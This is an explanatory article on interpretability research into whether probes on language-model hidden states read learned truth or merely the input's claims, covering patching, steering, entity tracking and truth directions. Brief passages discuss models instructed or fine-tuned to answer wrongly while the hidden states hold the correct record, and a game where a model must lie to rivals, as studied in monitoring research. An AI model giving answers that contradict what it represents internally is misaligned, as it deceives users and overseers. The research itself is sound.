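# Telling apart what a language model represents as true and what its input claims

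## What is the difference between representing a fact and reading a claim?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. In doing so, it produces many intermediate vectors of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have found that a simple classifier given only these vectors can often sort true sentences from false ones. But the classifier may not be detecting what the model represents as true, because the vectors also carry the content of the input, which may be wrong. If a user writes that Lyon is the capital of France, the vectors will carry some trace of that claim, and they may also carry a trace of what the network learned in training, that the capital is Paris. A classifier that responds to the user's claim can be mistaken for one that responds to the learned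 fact unless it is tested on false claims.

### From text to hidden states

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, and a stack of layers then revises that vector step by step. Every layer has two parts. Attention carries information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which is a small conventional neural network, then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces what it finds. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, layer $\ell$ turns the vector $h^{\ell-1}$ at a given position into

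$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

where $a^{\ell}$ is the contribution of attention and $m^{\ell}$ that of the perceptron. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, also known as an activation.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, so different layers can keep different information in different subspaces of one vector. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this arrangement to addressable memory. A single hidden state can therefore hold both who made a claim and whether the claim is true, without conflict.

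Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for that position and for each earlier position $j$, and writes

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

into the residual stream at $i$. Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the matrix $W_V$ selects what the head reads there, and $W_O$ fixes how it writes the result. Information only ever moves forwards. In "Lyon is the capital of France", the hidden states over "Lyon" cannot reflect the word "France", which has not come yet, so the last word is the earliest place where the model could represent the whole proposition.

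The matrices in these formulas are among the model's weights. In training, the model predicts the next token in passages of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Developers then fine-tune the model into an assistant, after which the weights normally stay fixed. The only information available in each run is then in those weights and the text of the prompt, as Lincroft and colleagues point out. Whatever a hidden state contains about the capital of France therefore came from the weights, the prompt, or both.

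### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that predicts some property from a hidden state. The commonest kind is logistic. Given a hidden state $x$, it computes

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $y=1$ might mean "this statement is true". Apart from the constant $b$, this is the form that *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) applies to the residual stream. To fit the weights $w$, a researcher runs the model on many statements and labels each one. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used sentences such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). The fitted $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a state lies along it, the higher the score.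 When the labels are true and false, the usual name for it is a truth direction. Note that the labels come from the researcher, who knows some geography, and not from the model.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, stress that a probe has access only to the hidden state, not to the prompt. This is less of a safeguard than it sounds, because the model computes the hidden state from the prompt and may retain much of the prompt in it.

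A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers change something inside the model and measure how the output changes. The causal interventions that recur in this literature are patching, steering and pruning.

Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two worked examples followed by "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:" and saved every hidden state. They then ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", which makes the statement false. Each time, they replaced one hidden state with its counterpart from the Toronto run and measured how much the balance between the answers TRUE and FALSE shifted. Replacing a state made a difference in three places: over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and over the end of the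 prompt, where the model was about to answer. They hypothesized that the states at the end of the statement represent its truth, and used the patching results to decide where to look when they tested this by other means.

Activation patching can locate different parts of a model depending on the pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching into it from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that deal with the language. The direction of copying also matters. Copying a state from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain the answer.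 The two tests can give different results. If an answer needs two components, restoring only one doesn't restore the answer, but damaging either one destroys it. If either component is enough alone, restoring one restores the answer, and damaging one has no effect.

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state. In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), the state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ becomes

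$$\tilde{h}_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. If $v$ is a truth direction, the push should make the model treat a false statement more as it treats true ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains the appeal of the method, which usually needs less data than fine-tuning and leaves the weights alone. As the title suggests, the effects are not always dependable.

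Pruning an attention head means removing it, which *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) defines as fixing the head's output at zero so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) applied this to models given text that contradicted their stored knowledge. Pruning one set of heads made the models rely more on the text, and pruning another made them rely more on memory. However, Heimersheim and Nanda observe that zero has no special meaning for an activation, so replacing an output with its average over many inputs is slightly better motivated. They also warn that backup heads can take over when the usual ones fail. In one study, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so a head can look much less important than it is.

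### Four things one hidden state can carry

"Whether the model represents this as true" is not yet a precise enough target for these tools. A hidden state can carry at least four kinds of information about the proposition that Lyon is the capital of France.

A model's internal state can carry the information that the input mentions a proposition, even if the input doesn't assert it. Somebody who writes "If Lyon is the capital of France, my atlas is out of date" mentions the proposition that Lyon is the capital of France without asserting it. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, made the general point that the same proposition may occur asserted in one place and unasserted in another. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) examined posts that quote hateful or false claims to rebut them, which language systems misclassified as hateful or false themselves. Prompts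 that explained the distinction between use and mention reduced these errors and only slightly reduced detection of genuine cases.

A hidden state can also encode that the proposition is being asserted, and by what source, such as a user, a document or a character. How a falsehood is presented can change a model's behaviour. According to *Belief in the Machine* (2024), language models that tended to reject falsehoods in direct fact-checking were less likely to do so when the prompt presented a falsehood as something a person knows.

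Then there is the described situation, which is what would be the case if the input were true. Philosophers know the problem from fiction, where "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" sounds true although there was no such man. One proposal, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fiction, is that we hear the sentence as short for "In the Holmes stories, Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective". A reader of a novel needs to keep track of what is true in the novel, and a model that predicts the novel's next sentence presumably does too.

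Finally, a hidden state can carry what the model's learned knowledge supports, meaning what the model stored in its weights and would answer with no other input. Any competent model has stored that Paris is the capital of France, for example. Learned knowledge is not the same as truth, since training can leave a model with a popular error or with nothing at all on some topic. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) contrasts knowledge in the model's parameters with knowledge supplied by the prompt, and points out that the two call for different standards. An answer that faithfully follows a false document is acceptable as a report of the document but not as a statement of fact. The boundary is slightly blurred because models also learn about stories in training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) includes "Peter Pan can fly", as a fictional truth, in the same collection as "Paris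 is the capital of France".

These five inputs all contain the Lyon sentence. The first is the sentence alone. In the second, a user writes "I think Lyon is the capital of France". In the third, a search tool retrieves an article that states it as fact. The fourth is a page of a novel whose narrator says so. The fifth, for a model that accepts images, is a photograph of a painted sign with those words on it. An ideal reading of each kind would return the following.

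| Input | Mentioned? | Asserted? | Holds in the described situation? | Supported by learned knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sentence | Yes | Yes in form, by nobody in particular | Yes | No |
| User's opinion | Yes | Yes, by the user, as an opinion | Open: there is a user who thinks so | No |
| Retrieved article | Yes | Yes, by the article's author | Yes | No |
| Novel | Yes | Only by the narrator, within the story | Yes | No |
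| Sign in a photograph | Yes, as lettering | Perhaps, by whoever painted it | Open: there is a sign with these words | No |

The last column is constant because no input changes the weights. A successful reading of learned knowledge should therefore give the same result in all five rows. But this may be hard to achieve with one fixed probe. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that adding context changes both the direction and the size of the vectors that separate true from false, in ways that depend on the layer.

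The column for the described situation is the most open to argument, because it depends on how much a reader trusts the speaker. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes two policies a model could follow when a premise precedes another statement. It could assume that whatever the text asserts is true, or ignore the assertion and rely on its own estimate of the premise. For example, the premise might be "Lyon is the capital of France" and the next statement "The French parliament sits in Lyon". Under the first policy, the premise should raise the score of the statement about parliament, while under the second, that score should be the same whether the text affirms or denies the premise.

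### Why ordinary text cannot decide between them

If Lyon is replaced with Paris, nearly every cell in the table reads "yes". Most text is like the Paris example. People who mention the capital of France are usually asserting something about it, and what they assert is usually true. The model also learned its geography from such text. A probe that scores well on this kind of text may be detecting any of the four kinds of information, and no amount of similar text will show which.

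Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reduces the difficulty to a game. A system prompt states the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then introduces himself as an ally or a rival and asks for it, and the model's task is to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on conversations with allies only. In every one of them the true value and the answer the task prescribes are identical, so the training labels for a truth probe and for a prescribed-answer probe are identical too. The researcher has fitted one probe and can give it two names. With rivals the labels are opposites. Let AUROC be the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so that guessing yields 0.5. Then, on the conversations with rivals,

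$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

by arithmetic alone, whatever the model is doing. A probe that ranks these conversations exactly backwards as a detector of truth is a perfect detector of the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls the complete agreement of two labels on the training data "perfect aliasing". The remedy is to train on cases where the labels differ, so conversations with rivals have to go in. That separates truth from the prescribed answer, but it leaves another pair unseparated: the prompt stated the bit, so even the improved probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt.

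Researchers usually train truth probes on lists of short statements, half of them false, rather than on ordinary articles. The true and false statements are asserted in the same way, so a probe that separates them cannot be detecting merely that a claim is mentioned or asserted. It could still be tracking something else that correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish what is true from what people commonly believe. Herrmann and Levinstein attribute the problem to the need for reliable labels. Researchers can only use claims whose truth is settled, and those claims also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists.

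A list of isolated sentences has another limitation, which matters more for the present question. Because no text surrounds the sentences, those supported by the model's learned knowledge are the same ones supported by everything it has to go on, including the input. A probe trained on the list could therefore be tracking either kind of support. The retrieved article about Lyon separates the two. But the article both asserts the falsehood and describes a situation in which it holds, so separating those would require the user's opinion or the novel. Interventions have a similar problem. Patching between a Lyon prompt and a Paris prompt changes the city, the truth of the sentence and the familiarity of the wording all at once, and any of these could cause a shift in the output.

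### What hangs on it, and the word "belief"

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to use such readings. Suppose a company runs a truth probe over its assistant to catch falsehoods. If the probe follows learned knowledge, it should react when the assistant tells a customer that Lyon is the capital of France. If it follows the input, it will miss the error whenever a user or a document has already put it in the prompt, which is when a check is most needed. Schouten and colleagues distinguish factual errors, which can occur whatever the context, from the kind of hallucination that consists in inconsistency. A summary of the article on Lyon should follow the article, while an answer to a geography question should follow the facts, and a probe that tracks one standard is unsuitable for enforcing the other. Likewise, if a probe has only picked up the user's opinion, it is no evidence that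 the model "believes" that opinion.

Sceptics argue that a language model only predicts sequences of tokens and so does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument wrongly infers how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, each of which can be met to a degree: accuracy on statements the model should get right, coherence across paraphrases and logical combinations, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model in producing its output. They leave open whether any model has a representation that meets these requirements. The requirements do not seem enough to distinguish learned knowledge from input, because a model could represent the events of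 a novel in its input coherently, and use that representation, without having learned those events in training.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) studies belief through behaviour in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. In each domain, Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases and asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each case. They then tested whether one number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicts the rest. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons; for weaker models, it was much less accurate. This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful summary of what the best models do. But each prompt described the case, so the inferred number blends what the model read with what it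 had learned. Smolin and Wilder also discuss whether the belief should be attributed to the underlying model, one conversation with it, or a persona it adopts, but they do not claim to settle the question.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) use "belief" in a more modest sense, as shorthand for the combined results of a truth probe and two behavioural tests. They acknowledge that the probe may be tracking something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. From here on, a model's "belief" means only what a named test measures.

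## Do models build an internal record of the situation a text describes?

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) was an early attempt to read the described situation out of a model's hidden states. In its opening example, a chest contains only a key, and then "You pick up the key". The reader has to infer that the chest is now empty. If the model's hidden states encode that the chest is empty, they contain more than a copy of the words.

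The models were BART and T5. Unlike Llama and most current language models, they have an encoder that processes the whole input before a decoder generates any output. Each token in the encoder can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the hidden states over an early sentence can reflect events that come later in the text.

### Beakers and rooms

Li and colleagues used two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of seven beakers ("the second beaker has 2 red") and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix. TextWorld texts are transcripts of a simple adventure game with rooms, doors and containers. The researchers fine-tuned each model to continue such texts, froze its weights and trained a probe on the encoder's hidden states.

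The probe tests one proposition at a time, such as "the first beaker has 2 green." It runs the proposition through the same encoder and averages the resulting vectors. It then averages the hidden states over the words in the story that introduced the first beaker. A linear classifier compares the two averages and labels the proposition true or false. TextWorld has a third label, "unknown", because the player may not have looked everywhere. Li and colleagues kept the classifier linear so that it would be too weak to work out the effects of pouring and could only read off what the encoder had already computed.

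With T5, the probe got the final contents of 75.5% of beakers exactly right, compared with 64.9% for the same probe on a network with random weights and 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. In TextWorld, it was right about 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects. It was less accurate on complete situations, recovering the contents of all seven beakers in 14.3% of cases and every fact in a TextWorld situation in 53.8%.

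Li and colleagues trained separate probes on single words of the opening list to find out where the information was located. A beaker's final state was easiest to read from the words about that beaker, especially the colour word. Probes on words about a different beaker did hardly better than always guessing the most common state. In TextWorld, the information was much less tied to mentions of the object itself. Reading an object's state from mentions of a different, randomly chosen object lowered T5's score only from 94.6% to 93.2%.

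Li and colleagues also edited the hidden states, using a form of patching. They used two texts that began with the same list of beakers. The first beaker was then drained in the first text, and the second beaker in the second text. They took the hidden states from the first text and replaced those over the second beaker's description with the corresponding states from the second text. If the hidden states record the beakers' contents, this combination should represent both beakers as empty, even though no actual text had produced it. T5's next instruction was compatible with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two sets of unedited states.

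Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, then looked at which beakers the probe had got right. Each instruction affects at most two beakers, so 62.7% of the states in the test were the same as the initial ones. In another 24.9%, the beaker was empty, which can be inferred from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held before. The probe scored 86.8% on these easy cases but 3.1% on the remaining 12.4%, which require combining the opening list with the instructions. TextWorld had a similar weakness, since a baseline that ignored the story and gave the most common answer from the training data reached 88.5%. In the editing test, the replacement states always came from a text in which the beaker was drained, so the edit may have carried over a trace of the word "drain" rather than a record of the contents.

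Little of the Alchemy result therefore remains as evidence that the models tracked changes. The editing test still shows, more narrowly, that hidden states over a beaker's description influence what the model writes next about that beaker.

### From tokens to propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, asked whether a model records which attributes belong to which person in passages where nothing changes. Each passage describes two people, each with a country, a favourite food and an occupation, which makes six propositions such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy). The model was Tulu-2-13b, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. A probe has to detect the names and attributes and also recover how they are paired, which researchers call binding. Detection alone can't distinguish "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru"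 from "Alice lives in Peru. Bob lives in Laos", because both contain the same names and countries.

The first of the method's three steps classifies tokens into concepts. To get a vector for each concept (60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations), Feng and colleagues averaged the hidden states associated with it at layer 20 of 40 and subtracted the average for its category. A token gets the label of the concept whose vector has the largest dot product with the token's hidden state, or no label if every dot product is below a threshold.

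The second step measures which concepts belong together. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had found that the hidden state over a name or an attribute is roughly a sum of two parts:

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k)$$

Here $E_k$ is the $k$-th person and $A_k$ is that person's attribute. The $f$ terms encode the content ("Alice", "Laos"), and the $b$ terms encode only that the two belong to pair $k$. If a researcher swaps the $b$ terms of Alice and Bob, the model answers that Alice lives in Peru.

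To find where in the hidden state these binding vectors lie, Feng and colleagues first erased them. They moved the binding vectors of both pairs to their midpoint, after which the model could only guess between the two countries. They then pushed one name in a direction $x$ and its country in a direction $y$, pushed the other pair the opposite way, and measured the average probability $F(x,y)$ of the correct answers. This rises above 0.5 only if the two directions match. The matrix of second derivatives $\nabla_x \nabla_y F$ therefore records which directions match which. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough: exchanging only that part of the hidden state between two names exchanged the answers too. From these directions comes a score for how strongly tokens $s$ and $t$ are bound,

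$$d(s,t) = Z_s^{\top} U S^2 U^{\top} Z_t$$

where the columns of $U$ are the 50 directions and $S$ holds their strengths.

In the last step, the algorithm takes each country, food and occupation detected in the first step, finds the name with the highest binding score, and outputs the pair as a proposition. The category determines the predicate, so a country produces a LivesIn proposition.

Feng and colleagues built the probes from passages in a fixed template and tested them on the same facts rewritten as short stories and then translated into Spanish. For comparison, they also asked the model questions about each passage. The table gives the share of passages with all six propositions right, followed by the overlap, which is the number of propositions in both the output and the correct set divided by the number in either.

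| Passage | Model's answers: all right / overlap | Probe: all right / overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Story | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Translated story | 0.40 / 0.78 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
| Template, with a misleading instruction | 0.07 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Story, with a misleading instruction | 0.04 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Translated story, model fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.68 |

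The two measures can differ a lot because one wrong pairing out of six makes the whole passage count as wrong but leaves an overlap of 5/7, or about 0.71. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 binding directions with random ones, the overlap on template passages fell to 0.33. This is the overlap when every concept is right but half the pairings are wrong (three propositions in common out of nine), so the binding step helps pair the concepts correctly.

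It is also the fragile step. When a passage described three people, the score did not clearly separate the second from the third. Word order also affected the results. When a passage introduced Alice and Bob and then said where "the latter" lived before saying where "the former" did, the probe got everything right in only 44% of cases. Pairing at random would give 25%, and pairing in order of appearance would give 0%, so the directions seem to carry a mixture of meaning and order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) argues that position is only one of three ways models retrieve a bound item. A model can also use the queried word to find the group that contains it, or follow a pointer directly to the answer's token.

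### When the answer is wrong and the record is right

The results in the lower half of the table are the main reason for interest in the method. In one test, Feng and colleagues added an instruction that pushed the model towards wrong answers. The model's accuracy fell sharply, but the decoded propositions hardly changed. In another, they fine-tuned the model to answer wrongly on one kind of input. The model then got nothing right, but the probe still recovered much of the passage's content. The third test, on gender stereotypes about occupations, used passages that stated each person's gender. The model answered less accurately when the text went against the stereotype.

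One would expect the first of these results, because a model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly needs a correct record somewhere in order to avoid the right answer. The stereotype test involved no such instruction, and the probe was much less biased than the answers but not free of bias. Feng and colleagues concluded that stereotypes affect both how the model binds a gender to an occupation and how it answers afterwards, which means the record itself was slightly wrong.

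Still, the tests show that a model's answer can be wrong about a passage that its hidden states represent correctly. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the model had misread the passage.

### Mentioned, in this box, or somewhere else

The propositional probes deal only with facts that are stated in a passage and stay the same throughout it. To study how models track changes, researchers mostly use a task that Kim and Schuster devised in response to the beaker experiments. The model receives a text that describes the contents of seven boxes and lists some operations (put, remove, move), and it must then state what one of the boxes contains. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, report accuracy separately for each number of operations on that box, because a model can answer correctly by copying the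 opening description when there are none.

In 2023, GPT-3 mostly repeated the initial contents, while the GPT-3.5 models, trained partly on computer code, did better. Results are better with more natural stories. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, asked where an object ends up after characters have carried things around. They found human-level accuracy in a Pythia model with only 410 million parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect however complicated the story. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the human participants had at most 40 seconds to read each story, whereas a transformer can attend to every word of it while answering. Current models can clearly say where things are, but that doesn't settle whether they keep a running record or work out the answer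 when asked.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested this with linear probes on CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Suppose a clock and a jar start in Box 2, an operation removes the jar, and the text ends with "Box 1 contains the". Tang and colleagues tried to read three things about each of 100 possible objects from the hidden state at that final "the".

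| Probe | What it should return | Clock | Jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Does the object occur in the text? | Yes | Yes |
| Local state | Is it in the box the question is about? | No | No |
| Global state | Which box is it in, if any? | Box 2 | None |

The mention probes did well in CodeLlama-13B. For objects that occur in the text, the local probes reached nearly 90%, where chance is about 50%. The global probes stayed below 30%, which is above their chance level of about 12% but far too low for a usable record. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect what is relevant to one box once the question has named it, rather than updating a picture of all seven boxes as they read.

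Even the accuracy figure for local state can mislead, because most objects in the text are not in the box in question and a probe can score well by predicting "absent" nearly every time. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually in it. Tang and colleagues also probed for local states earlier in the text, at the box number in each operation. Accuracy there was similar, at 88%, but about seven in eight of the objects that the probes placed in the box were not in it.

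A probe that recovers what the text mentions can look like one that tracks the current state, because the two usually agree. If the text puts the clock in Box 2 and nothing happens to it, the words "the clock is in Box 2" already give its final location. Removing an object should separate mention from state, but in these models it often doesn't, because of how they handle removal. Tang and colleagues found a signal over the name of a removed object that makes the model less likely to name that object later, whichever box the question is about. Erasing the signal over the object's name brought the object back into the answers, but erasing it over the box number did not. So the model rules out the object for every box instead of removing it from one box in particular. This always works in the original task, since no two boxes contain the same kind of object.

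Tang and colleagues used this to predict mistakes. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, where there is no hat, Box 3 should be unaffected. CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the hat from Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When two boxes each held a pill and the text removed one, CodeLlama also dropped the other in 56% of cases, and Llama in 27%. When the text removed an object and then put it back, CodeLlama failed in 62% of cases and Llama in only 1%, so cruder versions of the shortcut may fade as models get larger.

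This doesn't prove that models have no record of the whole situation, for two reasons. First, Tang and colleagues ran the probes without giving the models any worked examples. Under that condition, Llama-3.1-70B listed a box's contents correctly only 29% of the time after one operation on it, compared with 91% when given two worked examples. A model that tracks the contents badly is less likely to hold a good record for a probe to find. Second, the global probe reads a single vector, whereas the binding that Feng and colleagues found is spread over the passage, with each name and attribute carrying its own tag. The two findings are consistent if a model stores tagged pieces of the situation where the text introduces them and gathers the relevant ones when it is asked a question. Those pieces would be a kind of record, though the model would not be keeping an up-to-date picture of the whole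 situation.

### Recording a claim without accepting it

The lookup in the propositional probe has no step for handling denial. It assigns every country it detects to some name, so "Carol has never lived in Italy" would yield LivesIn(Carol, Italy) if the first step detects "Italy". The test passages affirm all their propositions, so the reported accuracy doesn't measure how the probe handles propositions that a text denies, supposes, or attributes to a mistaken character. A strong binding between Carol and Italy shows that the text connects them, but it is not enough to show that she lives there in the situation described.

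Even a probe that solved this problem and returned exactly what holds in the described situation would not show whether the model represents the description as true. The people and boxes in these experiments are invented, so nothing the models learned in training bears on where Carol lives or what Box 1 contains. Li and colleagues explicitly set background knowledge aside, and when Feng and colleagues call a decoded proposition "faithful", they mean faithful to the passage. A propositional probe with suitable categories should return CapitalOf(Lyon, France) when the model is given the retrieved article about Lyon, and it would be working correctly. Detecting the article's mistake would require reading out what the model learned in training, which researchers hope to do with truth directions.

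## What does a truth probe measure?

Truth probes trained on the same hidden states can have different directions, because the training methods optimize different things. The usual methods are difference of means, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search (CCS).

### Fitting a direction

Difference of means is the simplest. Let $\mu^+$ be the average hidden state over the true statements in the training set and $\mu^-$ the average over the false ones. The direction is

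$$\theta_{\text{mm}} = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Marks and Tegmark call this the mass-mean direction. They shift the data so that its average is zero, then score a statement with hidden state $x$ as $\sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}^{\top} x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

Logistic regression chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimize

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big], \qquad p_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i + b)$$

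where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. It finds the direction that best sorts the training statements, which need not be the direction along which the model stores truth.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a model adds $(1,0)$ to the hidden state if a statement about a city is true and $(-1,0)$ if it is false. It also adds $(2,2)$ if the city is famous and $(-2,-2)$ if it is obscure.

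| Statement | Hidden state | Dot product with (2, 0) | Dot product with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, famous city | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, obscure city | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, famous city | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, obscure city | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average $(1,0)$ and the false ones $(-1,0)$, so the mass-mean direction is $(2,0)$. Fame cancels out in the averages, so this is the direction in which the model stores truth. But a probe that uses this direction with a cut-off of zero misclassifies two of the four statements, because fame also moves the states along the first axis. Logistic regression finds the direction $(1,-1)$, which removes the effect of fame and classifies all four correctly.

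The ranking is reversed for steering. Adding $(2,0)$ to the false statement about a famous city gives $(3,2)$, the state of the true one. Adding $(1,-1)$ is enough to raise the logistic score from −1 to 1, but it gives $(2,1)$, a state that none of the statements produces. This state represents the statement as true but its city as only half as famous.

Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version, $\sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x)$, for classifying statements similar to the training set. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states around their class averages. If each coordinate in the example also has a small independent variance, say 0.1, then $\Sigma^{-1}\theta_{\text{mm}}$ is proportional to $(4.1,-4)$, which is close to the logistic direction.

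CCS does without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that could work even where human supervisors can't tell which answer is right. They write out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). They subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe $p(x)=\sigma(\theta\cdot x+b)$ then minimizes the average over all pairs of

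$$\underbrace{\big[p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always returning 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes this. The total loss is 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2, and almost zero for 0.99 and 0.01. The formula has no term for truth, and it doesn't determine which end of the direction is the true one. Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so the reported accuracy can't be lower than 50%.

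Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. It reached just 61.7% on GPT-J, the only model in the study that processes text strictly from left to right, as today's chatbots do. In another test, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models.

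### A direction that carries over between topics

Marks and Tegmark found evidence for a truth direction in the LLaMA-2 models of 2023. Besides sentences about cities, they used translations ("The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'"), number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and combinations with "and" or "or". They trained probes on one set and tested them on the others. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, every kind of probe trained only on number comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The two sets share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must have detected something fairly abstract.

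The 7-billion-parameter model grouped the number comparisons by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13-billion model separated true from false, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while the 70-billion model used the same direction for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that intermediate models may represent something like close association. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a sentence linking them is true unless it contains "not". Training a probe on statements together with their opposites should cancel such a feature, and it did improve transfer.

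They then tested whether the direction affects what the model says. The prompt had the same layout as in their patching experiment, with Spanish translations in place of cities. Marks and Tegmark added the probe direction to the hidden states at the end of false statements, scaled so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. If $PD$ is the average of $P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$, the normalized effect is

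$$\frac{PD^-_{*}-PD^-}{PD^+-PD^-}$$

where $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ are the values for true and false statements without the intervention, and $PD^-_*$ is the value for false statements with it. An effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones. The reverse test subtracts the direction from true statements.

| Training data | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
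|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
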